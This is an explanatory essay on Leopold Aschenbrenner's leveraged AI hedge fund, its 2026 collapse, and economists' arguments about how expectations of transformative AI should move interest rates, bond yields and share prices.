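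## A leveraged bet on AI, 2024 to 2026

The hedge fund Situational Awareness was an early investor in Anthropic and also borrowed heavily to buy billions of dollars' worth of shares in companies that supply AI developers. In 2024, its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, published a long forecast of the AI boom, and much of it came true. The fund returned 439% in the first half of 2026. In July it lost about two thirds of its value and sold most of its listed shares overnight to Citadel, Ken Griffin's firm.

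### The forecast and the fund

Aschenbrenner was a researcher at OpenAI until April 2024 and had no investing experience. That June he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay. He argued that AI had been improving exponentially as developers used more computing power and data, and that a few more years of this would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people. He expected developers to need far more chips, memory, data centres and electricity. He reported that people in San Francisco had gone from discussing $10 billion computing clusters to trillion-dollar ones.

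This was a year after Nvidia's sales forecast had convinced most investors that AI would matter. Aschenbrenner claimed they still badly underestimated how much. "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x," he said on a podcast, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025). He started the fund at about the same time, with money from the founders of the payments company Stripe and two other technology investors. It traded mainly listed shares because, he told one client, only the world's most liquid markets were big enough for it to profit fully from AGI.

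The fund bought shares in companies supplying the AI build-out and bet against companies that AI might hurt, mostly software makers. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn* reports that the fund bought shares in the Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix in late 2024 and joined Anthropic's funding round in early 2025. By early 2026 its largest American holdings were Nebius and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power, and the memory makers Sandisk and Micron. In May 2026, NDTV, an Indian news site, reported that the fund had over $1.5 billion of put options on Nvidia, which gain value when the shares fall.

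### Who made money

The fund's published returns are consistent with one another. Goldman reports a gain of 47% for the first half of 2025, and *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026) reports 67% for the second quarter alone, so the fund must have lost about 12% in the first quarter, when a cheap model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek frightened investors in AI shares. Gains of 33% and 56% in the third and fourth quarters bring the total for 2025 to about 205%.

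For 2026, the table shows how the value of $100 that a client invested in January changed, and what $100 invested on each later date was worth by the end of September.

| Date | $100 from January 2026 | $100 invested on this date, by the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January | $100 | $189 |
| End of May | $370 | $51 |
| End of June | $539 | $35 |
| End of July | about $180 | about $105 |
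| End of September | $189 | $100 |

The last row comes from a November letter to investors, as reported in Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. According to the letter, the fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year. The two figures are consistent, since $539 less 65% is about $189.

So the fund nearly doubled one client's money and lost two thirds of another's. Many clients' results seem to have been closer to the second client's. The fund managed a little over $1.5 billion in October 2025, which would have grown to about $9 billion by the end of May at the fund's rate of return. It managed more than $20 billion by then, and the difference came from money invested later and any returns on it.

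### What borrowing does to a fall

Suppose an investor has $1 of capital, borrows $3 and buys $4 of shares. If the shares rise 10%, the investor makes 40 cents, a 40% return. If they fall 20%, the shares are worth $3.20, and the investor has 20 cents left after repaying the debt.

The lender now has $3.20 of shares as security for a $3 loan, and another small fall would leave the loan partly unsecured. It makes a margin call. To get back to the original four dollars of shares for each dollar of capital, the investor can hold only 80 cents' worth and has to sell $2.40, or three quarters of the shares. (The alternative is to find 60 cents of new cash.)

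Then prices recover completely. The investor's remaining 80 cents of shares rise to $1, which leaves 40 cents after subtracting the 60 cents of debt. Someone who bought $1 of the same shares without borrowing has the whole dollar back.

In general, an investor who holds L dollars of shares per dollar of capital, and wants to keep that ratio after prices fall by a fraction d, has to sell this fraction of the shares:

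(L − 1) × d/(1 − d)

| Shares per $1 of capital | Capital after a 20% fall | Fraction of shares sold | Capital after a full recovery | Fall that wipes out the investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.80 | none | $1.00 | 100% |
| $2 | $0.60 | 25% | $0.90 | 50% |
| $3 | $0.40 | 50% | $0.70 | 33% |
| $4 | $0.20 | 75% | $0.40 | 25% |

The last column assumes that prices fall too quickly for the investor to sell on the way down.

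The example optimistically assumes that the investor can quickly sell $2.40 of shares at the market price. At a 10% discount, the sale would raise 24 cents less, a loss larger than the 20 cents the investor had.

### July 2026

AI shares fell sharply in July as investors worried about higher interest rates and the cost of the build-out. The fund's four largest disclosed American holdings were all down more than 35% for the month, according to *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026).

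The bets against software were supposed to offset this kind of loss, but when investors became more doubtful about AI, software shares such as Adobe rose and the fund lost on both sides. Shares in data centres do well if AI spreads quickly, and so do bets against software that AI might replace. The short positions therefore protected the fund from a general fall in the stock market, but increased its exposure to the forecast that AI would spread quickly.

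NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* reports that some banks had offered to lend the fund four to five times its capital, though Barclays turned it away because it held too much in one sector. Its lenders then wanted more collateral, so the fund sold shares to raise the cash. The sales pushed prices down and led to further margin calls.

Other traders made this worse. They worked out what the fund owned and sold the same shares short, expecting that it would soon have to sell, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). Many of the holdings were easy to guess because the fund had to disclose its American shares every quarter. A trading app also let people copy them. Shares in T1 Energy, a solar manufacturer, had jumped more than 20% in a day in May on the news that the fund had bought some. Buyers who followed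 the fund probably raised the value of its portfolio while prices were rising, and they had no reason to keep the shares once the fund was in trouble.

Aschenbrenner compared the fund's liquidation to a bank run, "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability", in a letter quoted by Sen and Saini (2026). The run came from lenders rather than clients, most of whom could not withdraw their money, according to the newsletter bitfinance in *A $45 Billion AI Fund Just Got Liquidated Like a Crypto Trader*. In 1999, client withdrawals had forced Tiger Management to sell. According to the newsletter, the AI fund had also spread its borrowing across four banks, each of which saw only part of the portfolio.

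On Friday 24 July the fund was still asking clients for new money by 1 August. By the following Wednesday it was trying to sell whatever it could, including $3.5 billion of its Anthropic shares, but the Anthropic deal fell through. Citadel bought the listed shares before the market opened on Thursday 30 July, at more than 10% below their market value. The *Financial Times*, as cited by 华尔街见闻, put the sale at about $16 billion. A 10% discount on that is $1.6 billion, or roughly a sixth of what the fund had left. Citadel took only the shares that the fund had financed by borrowing, according to *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026).

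The fund repaid its lenders and kept its private investments. "We came closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us," Aschenbrenner wrote.

### How big was the fund, and how much did it borrow?

Reports of the fund's size vary widely, partly because "assets" can mean either the clients' money or everything the fund owns, including what it bought with loans.

| Reported figure | Date | What it probably measures |
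|---|---|---|
| More than $20 billion | June | Clients' money around the end of May |
| $45 billion | Early July | Clients' money at a brief peak, or that plus some borrowing |
| $16 billion | 30 July | Listed shares that Citadel bought |
| About $10 billion | After the sale | Clients' remaining money, mostly in private companies |

The $45 billion figure, which appears in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) and elsewhere, is hard to reconcile with the loss the fund reported. A fall from $45 billion to $10 billion is 78%, but the fund told clients it had lost 67%. If it lost 67% and had $10 billion left, it began July with about $30 billion. The fund's earlier returns lead to a similar figure. It was up 270% at the end of May and 439% at the end of June, so it gained about 46% in June, which would have turned $20 billion into $29 billion.

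On that reading, clients lost about $20 billion in July. The larger estimates seem to start from $45 billion. The $30 billion in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026) is 67% of $45 billion, and Prajan's $35 billion is $45 billion minus $10 billion. These estimates could still be right if the $45 billion was all clients' money.

The reports on borrowing are harder to believe as they stand. Roytburg, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says Aschenbrenner borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. If that were true of the whole fund at the start of July, it would have owned at least $120 billion of shares, far more than anybody has reported. A 25% fall would also have wiped it out, and its main holdings fell by more than 35%.

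One explanation is that leverage rises by itself when prices fall. A fund with $1 of capital that borrows another $1 can own $2 of shares. If the shares fall 35%, it has $1.30 of shares, $1 of debt and 30 cents of capital. It has lost 70% of its capital, close to the real figure, and now owes $3.33 for each dollar of capital it has left. The fit is only rough, because Situational Awareness also had options, short positions and unlisted shares, and it sold a lot during the month. But the example suggests that a fund could get into this much trouble after starting with a fairly ordinary amount of debt.

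### After the sale

Aschenbrenner told clients at the end of July that the fund had removed all its leverage. The fund gained about 5% over the next two months and returned to the stock market in September, buying options on AMD, CoreWeave and the power supplier Bloom Energy, according to International Business Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner Returns to the Market After Situational Awareness' Rout* (2026).

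At the end of September, the fund's largest disclosed holding was more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October. Nobody outside the fund knows whether it still held them. If it did, it lost about $255 million, or only around 2.5% of a $10 billion fund.

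Some coverage made the autumn sound much worse. Klotter (2026), in *Nicht schon wieder* ("Not Again"), says the fund had lost 92% of its value in 2026 and had nine positions left. The September filing lists nine American shares and options, so the 92% is probably the fall in the value of disclosed holdings, most of which had gone to Citadel. It can't be the return to clients, who were up 88.5% for the year at that point.

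The November letter does not cover October. It says that after Anthropic's share offering, about 70% of the portfolio was in listed shares and 30% in private companies. Since the fund's disclosed shares were worth only about half a billion dollars in September, most of that 70% is presumably Anthropic. The fund's Anthropic stake was worth an estimated $5 billion before the offering. If it was worth at least that much at the offering price, the 45% rise by 4 December added more than $2 billion, several times what SharonAI could have cost the fund. The fund had tried and failed to sell much of this stake in July.

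*Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the letter forecasts that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will arrive in 2028 and that Nvidia will lose its advantage over competitors. Nvidia's shares had by then fallen far below their October peak. The fund had closed its short positions in July, more than two months before that peak.

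### Was the forecast good enough?

The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* gives the most common explanation, which is that the build-out Aschenbrenner predicted is happening, but borrowing forced him to sell just before some of the shares recovered. There is good evidence for the second part. The fund's holdings rose on the day news of the sale came out. Citadel got rid of more than 80% of the risk within three weeks, and the shares it sold kept rising, according to Bawa (2026), in *Citadel Bought Situational Awareness's Book "With Conviction"*.

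But similar shares fell again in October, when the fund was no longer being forced to sell. Nebius lost 35% and IREN, another data-centre company, lost 41%. So the fund's problems can't fully explain the July fall. Investors doubted that the spending would pay off, and the essay's forecast doesn't settle whether it will. An investor can be right that companies will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres but wrong about the profits of the firms that build them, as happened to the owners of fibre-optic cables.

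In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the forecast's dated predictions and found that they were more accurate on computing and energy than on politics. The first two mattered most to an investor in chip and power companies.

A client could still reasonably call the record excellent. Anyone who invested $100 at the start of 2025 had about $575 by September 2026, even after the July loss, while $100 in a fund that tracked the S&P 500 would have grown to about $120. This is strong evidence that Aschenbrenner knew something that prices did not reflect, but it is weaker than it looks because the borrowing that caused the July loss must also have produced a good part of the earlier gains. A fair test would compare the fund with an equally leveraged basket of AI shares, and nobody has published that comparison.

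The Free Press blames the size of the bets, saying that Aschenbrenner went "full Kelly". The Kelly criterion is a formula for how much to bet if you want your money to grow as fast as possible over the long run. If shares are expected to return m a year more than the cost of borrowing, and σ is their yearly volatility, then capital typically grows at a rate of about

Lm − ½L²σ²

where L is again the dollars of shares per dollar of capital. Growth is fastest when L = m/σ².

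Suppose an investor correctly expects AI shares to beat the cost of borrowing by 40% a year, an enormous margin, with volatility of 60%. The best L is then about 1.1, which involves almost no borrowing. With no borrowing, capital typically grows about 25% a year. At L = 2 it typically grows only 8% a year, and at L = 4 it shrinks by 72% a year, even though the forecast is correct. Holding four dollars of shares per dollar of capital would be best only if the investor expected a margin of 144% a year. So if the reports are accurate and the fund borrowed three or four dollars per dollar of capital for any length of time, it went well past full Kelly.

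I think the best explanation of July is that the forecast was good enough to make a lot of money, but no forecast could have justified that much debt, because AI shares are volatile enough to fall 35% in any month.

Aschenbrenner has been talking to banks and clients about borrowing again, and may raise new money in 2027, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. JPMorgan has withdrawn its lending, and the fund is looking for a chief risk officer. If the fund had resumed borrowing one dollar for each dollar of capital in September and put everything into shares that fell as much as Nebius did in October, it would have lost 70% again.

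## Interest rates and transformative AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner had to guess which companies would profit from AI, but a bet on rising interest rates avoids that guess. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish described this bet in an online post in January 2023 and thanked Aschenbrenner, among others, for his help. They argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term interest rates would already be high. Rates were low, so either such AI was a long way off, or anyone who correctly expected it soon could profit by betting that rates would rise.

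They used "transformative AI" to mean AI that causes a change as large as the industrial revolution, in one of two forms. AI that does what people want might raise economic growth to 30% a year, and AI that pursues other goals might kill everyone. Their argument concerns real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation.

### Why growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

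People save so that they can spend later. Those who expect to be far richer next year, or to have died by then, have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them a higher interest rate.

A little algebra shows how much higher. Suppose that an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ) to somebody who spends c a year. With γ = 1, a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. Spending will grow by g next year, there is a chance p that everybody dies first, and people discount next year's satisfaction at a rate ρ simply because it comes later. Lending a dollar is just worthwhile if the 1 + r dollars that come back are worth as much as the dollar given up:

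1 = (1 + r) × (1 − p) / [(1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ]

When the numbers are small, this is close to

r = ρ + γg + p

With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the formula gives:

| What everybody expects | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth | 1% + 2% = 3% |
| 30% growth | 1% + 30% = 31% |
| 2% growth and a 5% chance of extinction each year | 1% + 2% + 5% = 8% |

Real rates never passed 5% in the data Chow and colleagues collected. The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% in the autumn of 2021.

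Nobody is certain when transformative AI will arrive, so the rate should rise by much less than the second row suggests. A bond that pays $100 in thirty years is nearly worthless to its owner if AI has made everybody enormously rich by then, and completely worthless if everybody is dead. Its price should therefore be roughly the ordinary price multiplied by the chance that neither has happened. If the yearly chance is h, the price falls by a factor of e^(−30h), which raises the yield by about h. (A bond's yield is the yearly return to somebody who buys it now and holds it to the end.)

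This shortcut comes close to the results of the full model that Chow and colleagues ran in 2023:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, full model | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 50% within 5 years | 13.0 points | 13.9 points |
| 50% within 10 years | 6.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3.1 points | 3.3 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |

The shortcut also explains why the AI's friendliness hardly matters to a lender. In the full model, the 30-year rate rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the chance that the AI kills everyone goes from 0% to 100%.

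### Do rates really follow growth?

The evidence that higher expected growth raises real interest rates is fairly good. In their post, the three researchers compared real yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia with growth over the following ten to twenty years, and found that higher yields preceded faster growth. They warned that the data points overlap in time and aren't independent. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), adds professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries over thirty years and tests whether rates rise after bursts of valuable patents, which should raise expected growth. Rates rose in both tests.

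The latest version, from June 2026, again finds higher medium-term real rates where growth, or expected growth, is higher, according to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, updated July 2026). Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative link, but they mostly used short-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation. The June version also allows that uncertainty can lower rates, because people who can't tell how rich they will be may save more as a precaution.

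None of these countries has grown at close to 30% a year, so the argument extrapolates far beyond the data. Rates may also rise before periods of fast growth because firms borrow to build things, rather than because households save less. If so, an AI boom would still raise rates, but fear of extinction wouldn't.

There is much less evidence on extinction risk. Chow and colleagues found essentially no studies linking it to interest rates, so they looked at studies of people whose own life expectancy had changed. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people plan around their own deaths, but they don't show that millions of savers would respond the same way to a warning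 about AI.

### The bond trade

If real rates are too low, long-term bonds are too expensive, and an investor can profit by selling them short. For example, a 30-year inflation-protected bond might make a single payment of $100, adjusted for inflation, at maturity. At a real yield of 2%, it costs 100/1.02³⁰, or about $55.20. If the yield jumps to 5%, the price falls to about $23.10, and a short seller can buy the bond back for 58% less than they sold it for.

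If the jump comes ten years later, the bond has twenty years left and costs $37.70. The short seller then gains 32%, before interest on the $55.20 they received at the start.

| Real yield moves from 2% to | Gain if it moves at once | Gain if it moves after ten years, before interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −34% | −48% |
| 2% (no change) | 0% | −22% |
| 3% | 25% | 0% |
| 5% | 58% | 32% |

Interest matters a lot in the last column. If the short seller keeps the proceeds in a safe asset that earns 2% a year after inflation, the interest adds 22 percentage points to each row, so waiting costs nothing when the yield doesn't change. But if they also put up $55.20 of their own money as collateral, which earns 2% too, the yield's jump to 5% after ten years gives them a return of 5.8% a year after inflation. That is slightly less than the 6.6% that American shares have historically returned, even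 though the investor correctly predicted transformative AI.

The short seller also loses more from a fall in yields than they gain from an equal rise, and large moves are common. During 2022 the US 30-year real yield rose from −0.4% to 1.6%, for reasons that probably had little to do with AI. A fall of similar size would trigger margin calls.

The post overstates the profits because it estimates price changes by multiplying the change in yield by the bond's duration, a measure of how far away its payments are. For a fund with a duration of 20 years, a three-point rise in yield gives a 60% fall in price. This method is accurate only for small changes in yield. A single payment due in 20 years loses 44% of its value when the yield rises from 2% to 5%. The same method produced the claim that at least $1 trillion was available from betting against US government bonds, so that figure is probably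 too high as well.

Someone who shorted long-term bonds at the end of 2022 has probably made some money. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had risen from about 3.9% to 5.02% by 4 December 2026. If the 30-year real yield also rose by 1.1 points, the short seller gained about 20% before interest, or a little under 5% a year. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the S&P 500 has returned 16% a year and Nvidia 69%.

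By the shortcut above, even if AI had caused all of that rise in yields, investors would be putting the yearly chance of transformative AI only about one percentage point higher than in 2022. Other causes are likely. A Reuters columnist argued in 2026 that the AI boom and rising borrowing costs are closely linked, partly through the amount companies are spending, which Goldman Sachs puts at $7.6 trillion over five years. Those companies compete with other borrowers for the same savings. If that is right, investors shorting bonds can profit from the build-out even if AI never becomes transformative.

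### Being paid when money no longer matters

The main objection to the trade is that it may pay off too late to be useful. If yields stay low until the AI arrives, the short seller gains nothing if the AI kills everyone and little if it makes everyone rich. With γ = 1, a person who has become ten times richer values a 58% gain about as much as a 5.8% gain today. If yields instead fall by one percentage point, the short seller loses 34% in a world where they still need the money.

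The investor therefore has to profit before the AI arrives, which requires other people to change their minds first. If everyone knew the arrival date, nobody would make the trade, by the same backward induction that is supposed to rule out bubbles. Nobody knows the date, so the trade is still possible, but the short seller is betting both on transformative AI and on when ordinary savers and bond traders will come to believe in it.

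Chow and colleagues reply that the trade fails only if the change comes practically overnight and investors have not recognized it by then. In any slower transition, some investors would notice, and yields would rise while money was still useful. Prices can also move without much trading, because if all bondholders read the same alarming news, none will pay yesterday's price.

Their other reply is that the investor can borrow and spend the money now. If there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year and the interest rate is zero, someone who borrows $10 will repay $5 on average, and would gain on average by borrowing at any rate below 100%. They were thinking of charitable uses, such as paying for research on AI safety. This strategy works even if the bond market never comes to share the investor's view, but if everyone survives, the investor still owes $10 that has already been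 spent.

An American with a 30-year fixed-rate mortgage has made mild versions of both bets. They have borrowed for decades at today's rate, can invest the money they would have spent on the house, and won't get a margin call if rates fall.

A more basic doubt is whether the people who set bond prices think about AI at all. One reader of the post argued that prices only combine what traders think, and that traders have no probability in mind for transformative AI. Another pointed out that Jane Street, a large trading firm where plenty of people follow the AI debate, doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates. A trader who made such a bet would probably lose their job if they were wrong, and might not live to collect a bonus if they were right.

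Readers also argued about how quickly investors had recognised Covid-19. American shares began to crash on 20 February 2020, several weeks after some amateur forecasters had become alarmed. But 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries besides China confirmed ten or more new cases, so it may have been reasonable for investors to wait for evidence that the virus was spreading. At worst they were a few weeks late in recognising a kind of disaster that has happened before. A delay of years would be less surprising for transformative AI, which has never happened.

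Some investors did expect powerful AI soon, but bought AI shares instead. Shares can rise with each year's sales, long before the whole economy speeds up, and they pay off in the many futures where AI is very profitable but money still matters. Interest rates may barely move in those futures. Returns since 2022 strongly support this argument, although they come from the shares that turned out to do well.

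The three researchers argued that share prices are a poor measure of what investors expect, because faster growth raises both profits and the rate used to discount them. They did not claim that shares were a bad investment. A share that pays a $1 dividend next year, growing 2% a year after that, is worth $20 at a discount rate of 7%. If growth rises to 5% and the real interest rate rises by the same three points, the share is still worth $20. If γ = 2, the interest rate rises by six points and the share falls to $12.50. This applies to shares in general, and the share price of a company that gains a larger part of the economy can still rise.

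### What bond yields did when new models came out

The stock market's recognition date for AI was May 2023, when Nvidia issued its forecast. The bond market has had no comparable event, so Andrews and Farboodi looked for smaller movements around many events. They tracked US government bond yields from 30 trading days before to 30 trading days after each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model.

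The formula implies that yields should rise if a new model convinces investors that transformative AI is nearer. Around model releases, yields instead fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts often get early access.

The researchers then separated the good news from the bad using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. Forecasters there predict when a single AI system will pass a set of demanding tests, including one of robotics. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 of the releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group.

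To check whether this was luck, they drew thousands of sets of random dates, keeping the number in each year the same, and measured how often a fall this large appeared. After adjusting for the many bonds they tested, the probability for the 17 good-news releases was under 1% using a window of 15 trading days on each side, and 4% using 30. A second test, which doesn't assume that labs release models on random dates, gave 3% and 12%. They still found a fall when they dropped any one, two or three releases, though it was sometimes no longer statistically significant.

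They also checked whether investors had become less worried about extinction. Extinction would make both ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds worthless, so a change in that risk alone should move their prices by the same proportion. At long maturities, ordinary bonds rose more than inflation-protected ones, so something else must have changed too. Expected inflation may have fallen.

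The size of the effect is hard to believe. Thirty falls of 0.1 percentage points would add up to three points, but the ten-year yield rose over the period. Yields may have recovered after each six-week window, and 16 of the releases came in 2025, so close together that their windows overlap. Other news may also explain part of the effect. In a simple model that treats all investors as one person, with γ at 2, each release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year, or nearly 1.5 points over all thirty. It is hard to see why better AI would have made investors expect so much less growth.

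An earlier version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* used only releases from 2023 and 2024, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution summed up its answer as "No" in a 2025 post with the same title. The 2026 version leans towards yes, on the grounds that yields would not move around AI releases unless investors took seriously the idea that AI might change the whole economy. The facts are almost the same in both versions, so the answer depends on why yields fell.

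### Why good news might lower yields

The economist Caleb Maresca has published one model in which transformative AI sends interest rates soaring and another in which it lowers them. In the first, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), AI takes over all human work, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of this AI labour depends on how much capital it owns on the day the AI arrives:

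share = (kᵢ/K)^λ, divided by the average of this over all households

Here kᵢ is the household's capital and K is the average across households. At λ = 0 every household gets the same amount of AI labour, and the model reduces to Chow and colleagues' model without the extinction risk. At λ = 1 a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour, and at λ = 2 it gets 21% more.

Households save heavily to get ahead of each other, but because they all do it, none of them gains an advantage and they give up spending for nothing. The extra saving lowers the ordinary return on capital, but people still want capital because it comes with a claim on the AI. Bonds carry no such claim, so they have to pay much more interest to attract buyers. With λ at 1, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, against about 3% without this competition.

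Real rates are nowhere near that, so investors evidently don't expect this future soon. The result also depends on treating bonds differently from capital. If any kind of wealth would buy a share of the AI, people would be as happy to hold bonds as capital, and their extra saving would push interest rates down.

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) gives the abstract of Maresca's second model, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The outcome depends on who gets rich. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may own few shares and may lose their wages, so they save because they expect to be poorer even as the economy booms. An investor who shorts bonds in this model loses money despite being right about AI. Shareholders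 in general do well, because the expected return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%.

Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2023. They answered that the rich have more influence on asset prices, so a wealthy minority that expected to become much richer would save less and push rates up anyway. That argument is less convincing if the rich save a larger share of their gains, as studies of saving suggest. Andrews and Farboodi describe a model by Ricardo Caballero in which this extra saving lowers rates.

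Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying that his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That is a fair description, but a range from about zero to 16% is of little use to an investor.

A different kind of explanation concerns the US government's ability to repay its debt. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, start from official budget estimates, which imply that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, tax revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth should have the opposite effect, because taxes rise with incomes, while most spending on pensions and health care depends on the number of old people. This leaves more money for bondholders and makes their bonds safer.

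By their estimate, 0.1 points of extra growth a year would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, and lower yields by roughly 0.7 points. The ten-year yield fell by about 0.07 to 0.09 points around each of the releases they looked at, so each release could explain this by adding only about 0.01 points to expected growth. That is far more believable than a large fall in growth. Their calculation also lets real interest rates rise with growth, as Chow and colleagues say they should. Long-term government bonds could then gain from good news about AI even if the argument about saving were correct, which would make them a poor choice to sell short.

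The evidence is mixed, however. If government debt were becoming safer, insurance against a US government default should get cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi saw little change in its price. Corporate bond yields also fell around the good-news releases, and the gap between them and government bond yields did not widen. Congress could use up the windfall, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003.

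Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026) complicates all of these explanations. Nearly all the models in the original study are closed, meaning that developers keep them private and sell access. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from developers such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, bringing the sample to 24 closed and 23 open models. Thirty-year yields were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower 15 trading days after a closed release than 15 days before it. Around open releases, they rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points. When both kinds are combined, the effect is close to zero.

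Metaculus forecasts moved by similar amounts around both kinds of release, so investors' reactions to the speed of AI progress can't alone explain the difference. Investors may think that open models spread the gains more widely, which would fit Maresca's second model. Open models may also lead more firms to borrow and invest. Or some of the difference may be coincidence, since the rise around open releases is the weaker result and is hard to distinguish from the general trend in some of Björkegren's tests.

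Settling the matter would take many more releases. For now, an investor who shorts bonds in the expectation that AI will cause rapid growth needs to be right about the growth, who receives it, and what the American government does with the resulting taxes. Choosing between companies may be easier than betting against bonds.

### Paying extra for insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* treats AI shares as insurance against lost wages. Its model shows what that insurance would cost an investor who only wants a good return. AI agents wrote the paper mostly by themselves from an outline by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board.

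In one model, there is a small chance each year of a singularity, a sudden leap in what AI can do. Total output then rises by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, leaving the household a quarter poorer. With risk aversion (γ) of 4, an extra dollar becomes about three times as valuable to the household. AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, and other companies' dividends to 1.2 times. Because AI shares pay the most when households most need the money, investors bid up their prices in advance.

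If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. At 0.1%, the ratios are almost level, at 10.4 and 9.8. A risk of extinction shrinks the gap, because AI shares can't insure investors who don't survive. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, the ratios at a 1% yearly chance fall to 20.5 for AI shares and 12.0 for other shares.

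These prices imply the following returns at a yearly chance of 1% and no extinction risk:

| | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| The year of the singularity | 152% | 32% |
| Average, weighted by chance | 7.3% | 9.9% |

There is an 82% chance that twenty years pass without a singularity. In that case, $1,000 in AI shares grows to about $3,100, and $1,000 in other shares grows to about $6,400. Buying the AI shares still wasn't a mistake, because they were insurance against a singularity.

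Real prices don't clearly show such a premium. After its fall, Nvidia sells for about 13 times its latest earnings, which is low for a stock that investors value as insurance. Maresca's second model also predicts high average returns on shares, because its shareholders need to be compensated for taking risks, while Chen's household accepts a lower return to reduce a risk. Both can be right, since Maresca's model is about shares in general and Chen's is about the particular shares that would gain if workers lost out.

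In Chen's model, an investor who thinks a singularity is more likely than the market does can still come out ahead, but only if the true chance exceeds the market's estimate by a wide margin. If prices reflect a 1% yearly chance, AI shares have a better average return than other shares only if the true chance is above about 3%.
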